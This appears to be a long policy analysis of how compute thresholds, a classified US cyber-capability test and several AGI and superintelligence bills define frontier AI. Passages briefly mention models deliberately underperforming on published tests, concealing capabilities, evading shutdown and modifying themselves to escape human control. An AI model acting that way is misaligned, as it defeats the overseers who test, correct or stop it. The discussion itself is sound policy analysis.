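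DeepSeek-R1 is the usual example of distillation, and CSIS calls it a distilled model. But Epoch AI describes it as a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, so it better illustrates gains from later training. The most recent evidence is indirect. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) trailed closed models in cyber capabilities by only six to seven months. Distillation could help explain the short gap, but so could better algorithms or more compute.

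**Reinforcement learning after pre-training.** Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. The EU and California also count the later stages, and they are right to do so. Developers now use large-scale reinforcement learning to train "reasoning" models to work through problems step by step. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of effective post-training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations on each, its model is a frontier model in California, but it would not be if only pre-training counted.

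Adding up the compute from each training stage does not make the stages equivalent. For a while, companies got gains from reinforcement learning that would have taken far more compute in pre-training, so two models with the same total could differ considerably in ability. When GPT-4 was current, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued that the leading language models had consistently been trained with the most compute. GPT-5 broke that pattern for pre-training compute. xAI used more pre-training data for Grok 4 than anyone had before, but the model was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

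**Compute spent on answering.** A trained model can also do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts and picks the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model below a threshold as capable as those above it, and so "break this entire approach". Hooker cites estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, as do Heim and Koessler. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that would be equivalent to using between 3.2 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 operations in training, enough to pass the EU's upper threshold and possibly California's.

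Heim and Koessler reply that larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the ranking of models changes less than their absolute abilities. The gains are also limited. According to the 2025 paper on inference, a model at GPT-4's level might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in compute, though in one case performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

Legislators can't easily fix this by adding the compute used to answer prompts to the compute used in training. The compute used on an answer depends on the customer and the task, so the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* found no threshold regime that attached a duty to the compute used on answers. That compute is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while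 computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6.

**Narrow but dangerous models.** Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth as much training compute as general models, according to Heim and Koessler. In 2025, Epoch AI looked for biological models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. Newsom objected to SB 1047 that small specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. His objection therefore applies to every general threshold now in force at 10^25 operations or above.

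Biden's order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biology models. A protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it about sixfold, but Hooker saw no clear sign that models of this size were riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether compute thresholds suit biology, where data quality matters more and researchers know less about the effects of scale.

### Is a first filter enough?

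Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They argue that a compute threshold should only select models for a closer look, and that tests of the model itself should then determine which safeguards it needs. They compare this threshold to the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

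This answers some of Hooker's objections. For example, she points out that a threshold treats two models alike if they used the same compute, even if only one had safety training. That is acceptable for a first filter, because testing will reveal the difference. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that when a law mainly requires registration, a mistake means a company does some unnecessary paperwork. It argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate models well.

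The EU's rules fit this defence fairly well, since a provider can try to show that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier. The American state laws have no second stage, so a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model however it performs in tests. Relying on compute alone is tolerable while the duties are mostly to publish and report, and Heim and Koessler accept that a crude measure can trigger requirements that cost little to meet. It is harder to justify for Illinois's yearly independent audit, especially if the number of covered models grows as Epoch AI expects.

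Hooker's technical warnings have held up well. She stressed gains after pre-training before reasoning models made them obvious, and Epoch AI's efficiency estimates also support her warnings. Cohere, the model developer whose research lab she led, had an interest in the matter. It published *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, and developed one of the small models she praises. Two of her complaints are now out of date. In July 2024 no model was known to exceed the American threshold, and she worried that it might become "decorative", but Grok 3 crossed it seven months later. She also objected that nobody had specified how to count operations, which the Commission's guidelines now do in some detail.

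Heim and Koessler were right that a threshold is better for choosing which models to examine than for judging how risky they are, but wrong to expect later training to remain a small part of total training compute. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, yet GPT-5 came out only about fifteen months after their paper.

The case for using a training-compute threshold as a first filter is much stronger for harmless models above it than for dangerous ones below it, because further testing can show that a model caught by the filter is harmless, but nobody is required to test a model it missed. The EU partly fixes this by letting the Commission designate a smaller general-purpose model as having systemic risk, although a narrow biological model may not count as general-purpose. California's legislators removed a weaker provision for smaller developers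 before passing SB 53, so that law imposes no duties for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, whatever the model can do.

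## The US federal test for a covered frontier model, which is classified

In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), created the category of "covered frontier model" for AI models that pass a threshold on a test of hacking and other cyber abilities. This approach is more direct than counting operations and can identify a dangerous model that a compute threshold would miss. But the test is classified, so a developer cannot tell from the order whether its model is covered.

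### What the order provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber defence agency CISA 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for "advanced cyber capabilities" and determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is unclear from this wording whether the director only sets the threshold or also decides whether each model meets it. Press reports generally assume the director does both, which is probably right, since the order doesn't assign the decision on each model to anyone else.

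The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building would be covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help the government choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order does not define a trusted partner, but it lists secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure as the aims of early access. Another section mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models.

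Under the order, the 30 days for review come before the developer's planned release of the model to "other trusted partners". The order doesn't limit how long those partners can have the model before everyone else does. Many summaries, including PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), instead place the review in the month before public release.

Under section 3(c), section 3 cannot be read to authorize any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right enforceable against the government. On paper, then, the order gives developers no duties or enforceable rights.

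The category is also narrower than the one in Biden's 2023 order, which covered help with weapons and evasion of human control as well as cyberattacks. The text of the new order would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking.

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May. He rejected it hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The main change afterwards was a shorter review, cut from 90 days to 30 according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the 90-day testing as mandatory, probably mistakenly. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* compares the order with the leaked draft and treats the review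 as nominally voluntary in both, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two texts nearly identical.

### The government intervenes before the framework exists

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two new models: Claude Mythos 5, the stronger at cyber tasks, and Claude Fable 5, the version for the public. The ban included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* explains that this amounted to a ban for everyone, because a company can hardly sort the users of a mass-market product by nationality overnight. Anthropic withdrew both models within a day.

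The government did not publish the directive, and none of the explanations reported here involves a test score. Anthropic said the directive cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with Fable 5. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real cause was the administration's long feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models.

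On 26 June the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited group, which DW describes as a few American cybersecurity firms. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview instead of the open release it had planned. OpenAI said it did so at the government's request and had told officials which partners would take part. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting such a process to become "the long-term default".

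The two restrictions ended within days of each other. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Access returned from 1 July, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Google announced on 21 July that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

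All this happened before the agencies had finished the framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an index of government records withheld in a later lawsuit. The index lists emails, beginning on 25 June, that told AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared to use "a covered model" before release. It dates the framework itself 31 July, five weeks after the first of these emails.

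### An unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was complete, but would not discuss its contents. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them that the public would not see it.

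Most of what outsiders know about the framework's definition comes from leaks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed on the meetings describe a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They say the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who gave the same account.

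The framework's description differs from the order's definition, which uses only a threshold for cyber ability. "State-of-the-art" returns to the relative sense of "frontier" that companies used in 2023, and "national security risk" could cover far more than hacking. The classified test may settle what both terms mean in practice. If it doesn't, even the participating companies have a vague definition, and a model could meet the order's test without fitting the framework's description.

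With the test classified, outsiders have written their own definitions. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered frontier models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" today's most advanced ones. This is essentially the British definition of frontier AI, and it doesn't mention cyber capabilities.

The reported terms of review are more concrete. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and the developer's employees would have limited access. Nolan points out that earlier proposals have overlooked internal use of unreleased models, so this could improve safety. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible, so a company would learn the government's view only after paying for the training.

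In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They argued that the government has a "fundamental responsibility" to share the parameters of the review (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

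The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for its release. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) announced the request and the lawsuit. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The framework takes up seven pages, a draft of the executive order another seven, and the messages to companies about trusted partners the other 46. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

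The official position on the framework seems to have changed between August and October. In August the White House official told Axios that the administration doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified, which suggests that the framework was unclassified. In October the government withheld it partly under the national security exemption, which covers only classified information. Either somebody classified the framework in between or the official's remark was imprecise.

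*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October analysis for the legal site Lawfare, still listed basic matters as unknown, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the text, and whether a participating developer can still share its model with foreign governments.

### Why open models are outside it

According to the leaks, the framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies at the August meeting that the framework might cover open models later.

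Part of the explanation is that the framework depends on cooperation, and Chinese laboratories, which make many of the best open models, have no reason to hand them to the NSA. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He expects any limits on Chinese models to come through separate rules on access and government purchasing.

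That doesn't explain why American open models are excluded. The case for testing before release is stronger for them, because their developers cannot recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in a day. The exclusion also limits what the review of closed models can achieve. If Epoch AI is right that open models are about half a year behind closed ones in cyber ability, a skill that worries the NSA in a closed model will probably be available in an unreviewed open one within a year.

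The effect on competition is harder to predict. Open developers avoid a possible delay of a month or more, which the former Biden adviser Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Axios could help Chinese open-source companies. But according to Nolan, some open developers fear that customers may prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Both effects are possible, because a company racing to release will care most about delay, while a bank buying software may care more about approval.

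Because of the exclusion, a developer could avoid review by publishing a model's parameters, which would take the model out of the category. Its abilities would be the same, but available to everyone.

### What a developer can find out

A classified definition may be precise, but it works like an undefined term for anyone who can't read it. A company can't work out in advance whether its model will be covered, as it could if the test were a compute threshold. It can only ask the government about a model "under development". The government shares its assessments "as appropriate", so a developer may learn whether its model is covered but not how close it was to the threshold.

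Asking is also easier for some companies than for others. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry worries that firms left out of the briefings won't volunteer because they know too little about what they would be volunteering for. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the preview largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Many companies with less advanced models will probably never be covered, so not knowing the test may do them little harm. The secrecy matters more to a company just behind the leaders, which might be covered next year and can't plan for it.

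The order gives developers no procedure for contesting a finding, whereas the EU has one for rebutting a classification. A company that suspects a test result is wrong cannot rerun a test it has never seen. Its remedy is to decline to take part, which is a good option only if declining has no consequences.

It is also unclear when a review ends. Suppose a developer gives the government a covered model on 1 March. The government can use it until 30 March, and on 31 March the developer can release it to trusted partners. The order doesn't specify when the developer can release it to the public, or whether silence from the government counts as consent. The waits in the summer were short. Anthropic's models were unavailable to the public for 19 days, and GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview. But neither company could have known at the start that its wait would be short, and both restrictions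 ended when officials agreed to lift them.

### The case for secrecy

The government has good reasons to keep at least the test itself secret. If it published the tasks, a company could train a model to do badly on them while remaining good at hacking. Foreign laboratories could train their models on the tasks, and some tasks might reveal weaknesses in real systems. In its October letter, the government claims that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", though it applies this claim to far more than the test. It says it is withholding the names of trusted partners because they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Mitchell also defends the secrecy by saying that the framework is still evolving.

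But American security rules often rely on published thresholds. Export rules have long controlled encryption products with symmetric keys longer than 56 bits. The rules on advanced chips use a score for processing performance, with 4,800 as a main cut-off. American officials have accepted that foreign governments can read these numbers, because companies need to know when they require a licence.

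US export controls almost included a published threshold for AI models as well. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, export controls normally assign items to numbered categories, and a Biden-era rule would have created one for model weights, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, which is one reason the essay considers export law a strained basis for the action against Anthropic.

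The comparison with encryption is limited. Anyone can read a key length in a product's specifications, and a manufacturer can't get below 56 bits without actually weakening the product. A hacking test is much easier to spoil. Publishing only the threshold wouldn't help much, since a company can't interpret a pass mark of, say, 70 percent without seeing the questions. The government could instead describe the abilities that concern it, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a major operating system without human help, and developers could then check for them with their own tests.

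Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction is about right, because publishing how the government selects partners, how long it can take and whom to ask for a second look would teach readers nothing about hacking. Even the argument about customer lists supports hiding only the customers' names, not the rules for choosing among them.

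### Does it amount to licensing?

On 26 June, the day OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had in effect created an involuntary system of preapproval. Three days later, Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) made a similar argument, citing GPT-5.6 as evidence that the government was not just singling out Anthropic. Conner's article for the Center for American Progress makes the fullest version of the argument. It says that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public does, and that the export controls on Anthropic are the implicit threat that makes other companies cooperate.

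The main argument on the other side, which Just Security pointed out in June, is that the administration could not create mandatory licensing without statutory authority and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The order cites no such authority and disclaims any plan for mandatory licensing. BGR considers a voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by licensing. In law, a licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be illegal, and the order makes no release illegal. But the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and another clause preserves whatever powers agencies already have. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without contradicting the text. The Center for American Progress calls this a stark contradiction, which fairly describes the policy but not the order's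 wording.

"De facto licensing" is a reasonable description of what happened in June and July, when one company lost access to its market until it accepted conditions and another waited for the government's approval, which it received. The evidence is weaker for the period since August, when the framework was supposed to replace improvised decisions, because the public can't see whether companies submit models freely or under pressure. The clearest test would be for a leading company to release a powerful closed model without offering it for review. If nothing happened to that company, "voluntary" would be accurate.

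Developers would in some ways be better off under an ordinary licensing system, since applicants can usually read the criteria and appeal a refusal. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos 5 may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to impose such restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Such a law would give the government more explicit power than the order does, but companies could read it and challenge its use.

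## AGI and superintelligence in American bills and statutes

Members of Congress have also begun to write bills about AI beyond today's frontier, which they call AGI or superintelligence. How much the wording matters depends on its legal consequences. Officials who only have to study AGI can settle on a definition as they go, but a company that could be shut down for building superintelligence needs to know beforehand what it must not build.

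### A Pentagon committee on AGI

Section 1535 of the annual defence act, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials and officers. The committee must draw up a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist now, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI.

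Kraus (2026), in the Lawfare article *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes AGI as "undefined in the statutory text". The enacted text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), mentions artificial general intelligence four times but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem". Outside its definition, "innovation ecosystem" appears once, in the list of members.

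The bill behind the section, U.S. Congress' *S. 2604* (2025), did define AGI. Senator Mike Rounds introduced it in July 2025, and it would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". It described AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems built for specific tasks. The definition doesn't specify which humans to compare with or how to count tasks. The word "potential" makes it looser still, because a system could have that potential without ever showing it in a test.

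The final text is also broader. S. 2604 called for a strategy for adopting AGI, whereas section 1535 calls for one covering "advanced or general purpose artificial intelligence". An ordinary chatbot could be general-purpose without being anywhere near AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, miss this difference when they summarise the strategy as covering "advanced AI and AGI". A practical advantage of the broader wording is that the committee can't avoid its work by deciding that AGI is a long way off.

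Commentators have supplied their own definitions of AGI in the absence of a statutory one. Kraus says AGI commonly means AI that could automate most job functions that now require human thinking. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses IBM's description, in which AGI can match or exceed people "across any task". A system that matched people at most tasks and failed badly at a few would be AGI under S. 2604 but not under IBM's description.

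The gap probably does little harm. The section puts no duties on companies, and the committee must meet every three months, report by 31 January 2027 and close at the end of that year. Basumallik and colleagues worry more that the committee has no staff or budget of its own. They found no public sign by 30 June 2026 that the Pentagon had set it up, although it was due by 1 April, and a better definition of AGI would not have helped the Pentagon meet that deadline.

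### S. 2938: fines by number, studies by description

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has separate terms for the systems it regulates and the systems it is meant to guard against.

The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike SB 53, its definition does not require the system to be general. The developer must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody may deploy such a system without complying, and the fine is at least $1 million a day.

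"Artificial superintelligence" has no number. It means AI that exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit, all of these characteristics:

- It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments", in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

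A developer can't measure any of this before the system exists, but could forecast it from earlier models. Testers could check a finished model's autonomy by giving it longer and longer assignments, but the bill doesn't specify what counts as "long" or how often the model must succeed. They would need a list of domains and a group of people for comparison to check its cognitive performance. The self-modification condition is the hardest to rule out, because "potentially" and "could plausibly" cover almost any system with access to its own code.

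This hardly matters in S. 2938, because its definition of superintelligence only determines what the Department of Energy must study. The department would advise Congress on whether AI systems could reach superintelligence, and propose ways to prevent or manage it, including nationalisation. The bill's fines depend on a count of operations, which gives companies the certainty they need. This division is sensible as long as nobody uses the definition of superintelligence in a ban, since it is only precise enough to give officials a subject to study.

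The number would be hard to update. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which is nearly as hard as amending the law. The bill also defines "computing power" to include resources for running a model, which is odd because the threshold is about training. A court would probably rely on the word "trained" and exclude those resources.

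The text of S. 2938 may spread further. Senator Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). A much broader draft bill from her office includes a title on AI risk whose three section headings match those of S. 2938.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

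*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the sponsors, Sanders and Casar, covers a system whose cognitive abilities equal or surpass those of people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such abilities. This wording is so close to S. 2938 that the drafters very likely started from it. They kept the comparison with human performance and dropped the conditions on autonomy and self-modification. Under S. 2938, officials have to plan for a system only if it has all three characteristics, but under the summary a prison sentence requires only one.

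The summary's definition of superintelligence is also nearly the same as S. 2604's definition of AGI. In ordinary usage, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains, AGI would equal human reasoning and superintelligence would surpass it. The summary therefore described a ban on AGI, which it called superintelligence.

The bill itself appears narrower. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that its text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, likewise paraphrases the definition as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The original press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*,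 had already used "surpass human intelligence", so the sponsors published two different tests on the same day, and a system that only equalled people would be illegal under just one of them.

The bill also counted a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The summary's version included "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is far easier than disempowering humanity, and a system good at hacking or propaganda might manage it. Testers could measure those skills separately in a finished model, but they couldn't safely test the whole ability.

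The ban covers development, so a company would have to predict the results of these tests or risk learning from its own evaluation that it had already committed the crime. The bill deals with much of this problem through a second category. According to Stan, it would pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. Companies building such systems would then need a charter from the department.

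This threshold of 10^25 matches the EU's and is lower than the 10^26 in most American texts. It would stop most candidates for superintelligence before anyone had to decide whether they were superintelligent. The definition of superintelligence would matter mainly for models below 10^25 and for deciding what the department could never permit.

The bill also refers to "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. These are easier to test for than superintelligence, but accounts differ on how the bill treats them. Roll Call describes a ban on systems that display them, while Stan calls self-modification a warning sign to watch for. A ban would be very broad, because existing chatbots can already deceive people.

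### One model under two definitions

OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the day Sanders announced the ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could qualify as AGI.

Under the sponsors' summary, Astra has a good chance of counting as superintelligence. It at least matches an average adult in writing, programming, mathematics, translation and much else, which is a broad range by any ordinary standard. OpenAI could object that Astra should be compared with experts in each field. That would make it harder to show that Astra qualifies, but the summary requires only "a broad range" of domains, not most of them.

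Under S. 2938, OpenAI would have more ways to argue that Astra is not superintelligence. It could accept that Astra matches people in most domains but deny that it works effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, as opposed to well-defined software tasks. It could also deny that Astra can modify its own functions. That argument depends partly on the distinction between models and systems. An AI agent can often rewrite the tools and instructions around its model, but it can't change the model's trained parameters unless somebody gives it access to them and to the computers needed for further training.

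Astra is probably superintelligence under Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, but not under S. 2938. Even if Astra did count as superintelligence under S. 2938, OpenAI's duties would not change, because they depend on whether training took more than 10^26 operations. The answer is less certain under Sanders and Casar's bill itself, which would require Astra to beat people in most domains. It might beat average adults, but probably not specialists in each field.

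### Bills that avoid both terms

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Obernolte prepared in July, defines neither AGI nor superintelligence. It repeats California's definition of a foundation model and the 10^26 threshold, then classifies developers by their revenue and spending on AI development. A large frontier developer has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

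Companies can apply these tests using their own financial accounts. But a well-funded laboratory with no sales would not be a large developer, even if it were close to building superintelligence. The same is true under New York's revenue test.

The bill also repeats a mistake from Obernolte and Trahan's June draft by counting a "substantial modification" towards the 10^26 threshold. Officials would have to set the threshold to cover the models that present catastrophic risk, but they could only raise it. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, officials would have to ask Congress to lower it.

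Representative Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would require certain entities to be able to shut down their technology. FindLaw describes several triggers for an official order to slow or stop a model: an attempt to conceal its true capabilities, evasion of shutdown, ten or more deaths, or over $100 million in damage. Officials could apply these without deciding whether a model was AGI. The death and damage triggers are the clearest, but they apply only after the harm. The concealment trigger could apply earlier, but only if officials detect the concealment.

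| Text | Test | What depends on it | Can a developer apply it before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1535 | AGI, undefined | A committee's studies | No |
| S. 2604 | Potential to match people across most cognitive tasks | A committee's studies | No |
| S. 2938, "advanced" system | More than 10^26 operations | Testing, disclosure and fines | Yes |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | Autonomy, human-level performance and self-modification | Studies and policy options | No |
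| Sanders–Casar bill, "advanced" system | 10^25 operations or more | A pause, then a charter | Yes |
| Sanders–Casar bill, superintelligence | Beats people in most domains, or could disempower humanity | A permanent ban with prison terms | No |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus revenue and spending for larger developers | Safety frameworks and audits | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Concealment, evasion of shutdown, or serious harm | An order to slow or stop a model | No, it concerns behaviour in use |

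### "Super intelligence" as a name for all AI

While Sanders was trying to ban superintelligence, President Trump adopted the word as a name for AI in general. In September he said that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", Roll Call reports. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), the federal standards institute's main page on AI, has carried the new name since at least 30 September.

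The order has little immediate legal effect. Mills (*Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence*, 2026) reports that it applies to official communications and non-statutory documents, and Dickey (*AI by any other name?*) notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. But according to Stanciuc (*Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. That deadline fell on 28 November. In early December, Giella (*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026) found that some agencies still used "AI".

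If Congress adopted the president's usage, a spam filter could count as "super intelligence" under one federal law while another made it a crime to build "artificial superintelligence", and only the word "artificial" would distinguish the two terms.

Others use the new term, "superintelligence", in a narrower sense. The Foundation for American Innovation renamed its AI policy programme after it, and Hammond's *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* defines it as persistent, goal-directed agents that "exceed human experts along multiple dimensions". Two dimensions might be enough to meet this definition, in which case some existing agents would qualify, even though they fall well short of what Sanders and Casar's bill would ban.

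### Proposals to make AGI measurable

Researchers have tried to supply the details that these definitions lack. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. The paper reserves "superintelligence" for a general system that outperforms everyone.

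This scale would settle which humans to compare AI systems with. Competent is the second of its five levels, so the ban in the Sanders–Casar summary could have covered systems three levels below the paper's superintelligence. However, the paper did not list the tasks, and a legislature that wrote "expert level at most cognitive tasks" into a statute would still need such a list.

*A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many co-authors, defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this into ten abilities taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory. Each ability counts for 10 percent of the total score, and a system must score 100 percent to qualify as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5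 a little under 60 percent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

The equal weights are a choice rather than a finding. A model with no long-term memory could score 90 percent and still be unable to do most jobs, as the paper acknowledges. Tests designed for people may also mislead when used on machines. A person who does well on a reasoning test can usually handle related problems in daily life, but a model may do well because it trained on similar questions.

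A score based on human abilities is also a poor guide to danger. A model could score far below 100 percent and still be excellent at hacking, so a law aimed at cyberattacks would do better to test hacking directly. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued more broadly in 2025 that AGI is not a useful milestone, because economic effects depend on how people adopt the technology and do not arrive suddenly at any threshold of capability.

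Timing remains the main obstacle to a ban on development, because both proposals measure finished models. A regulator could use the proposals to decide whether a company may release a model, but before training, the company would have only a forecast of the results.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft faced the same problem in a contract. For years, Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's technology from before AGI, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had been reached. OpenAI's charter loosely defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which left the board plenty of discretion. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, OpenAI would instead have a reason to deny that a model was superintelligent, since admitting it would mean admitting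 to a crime.

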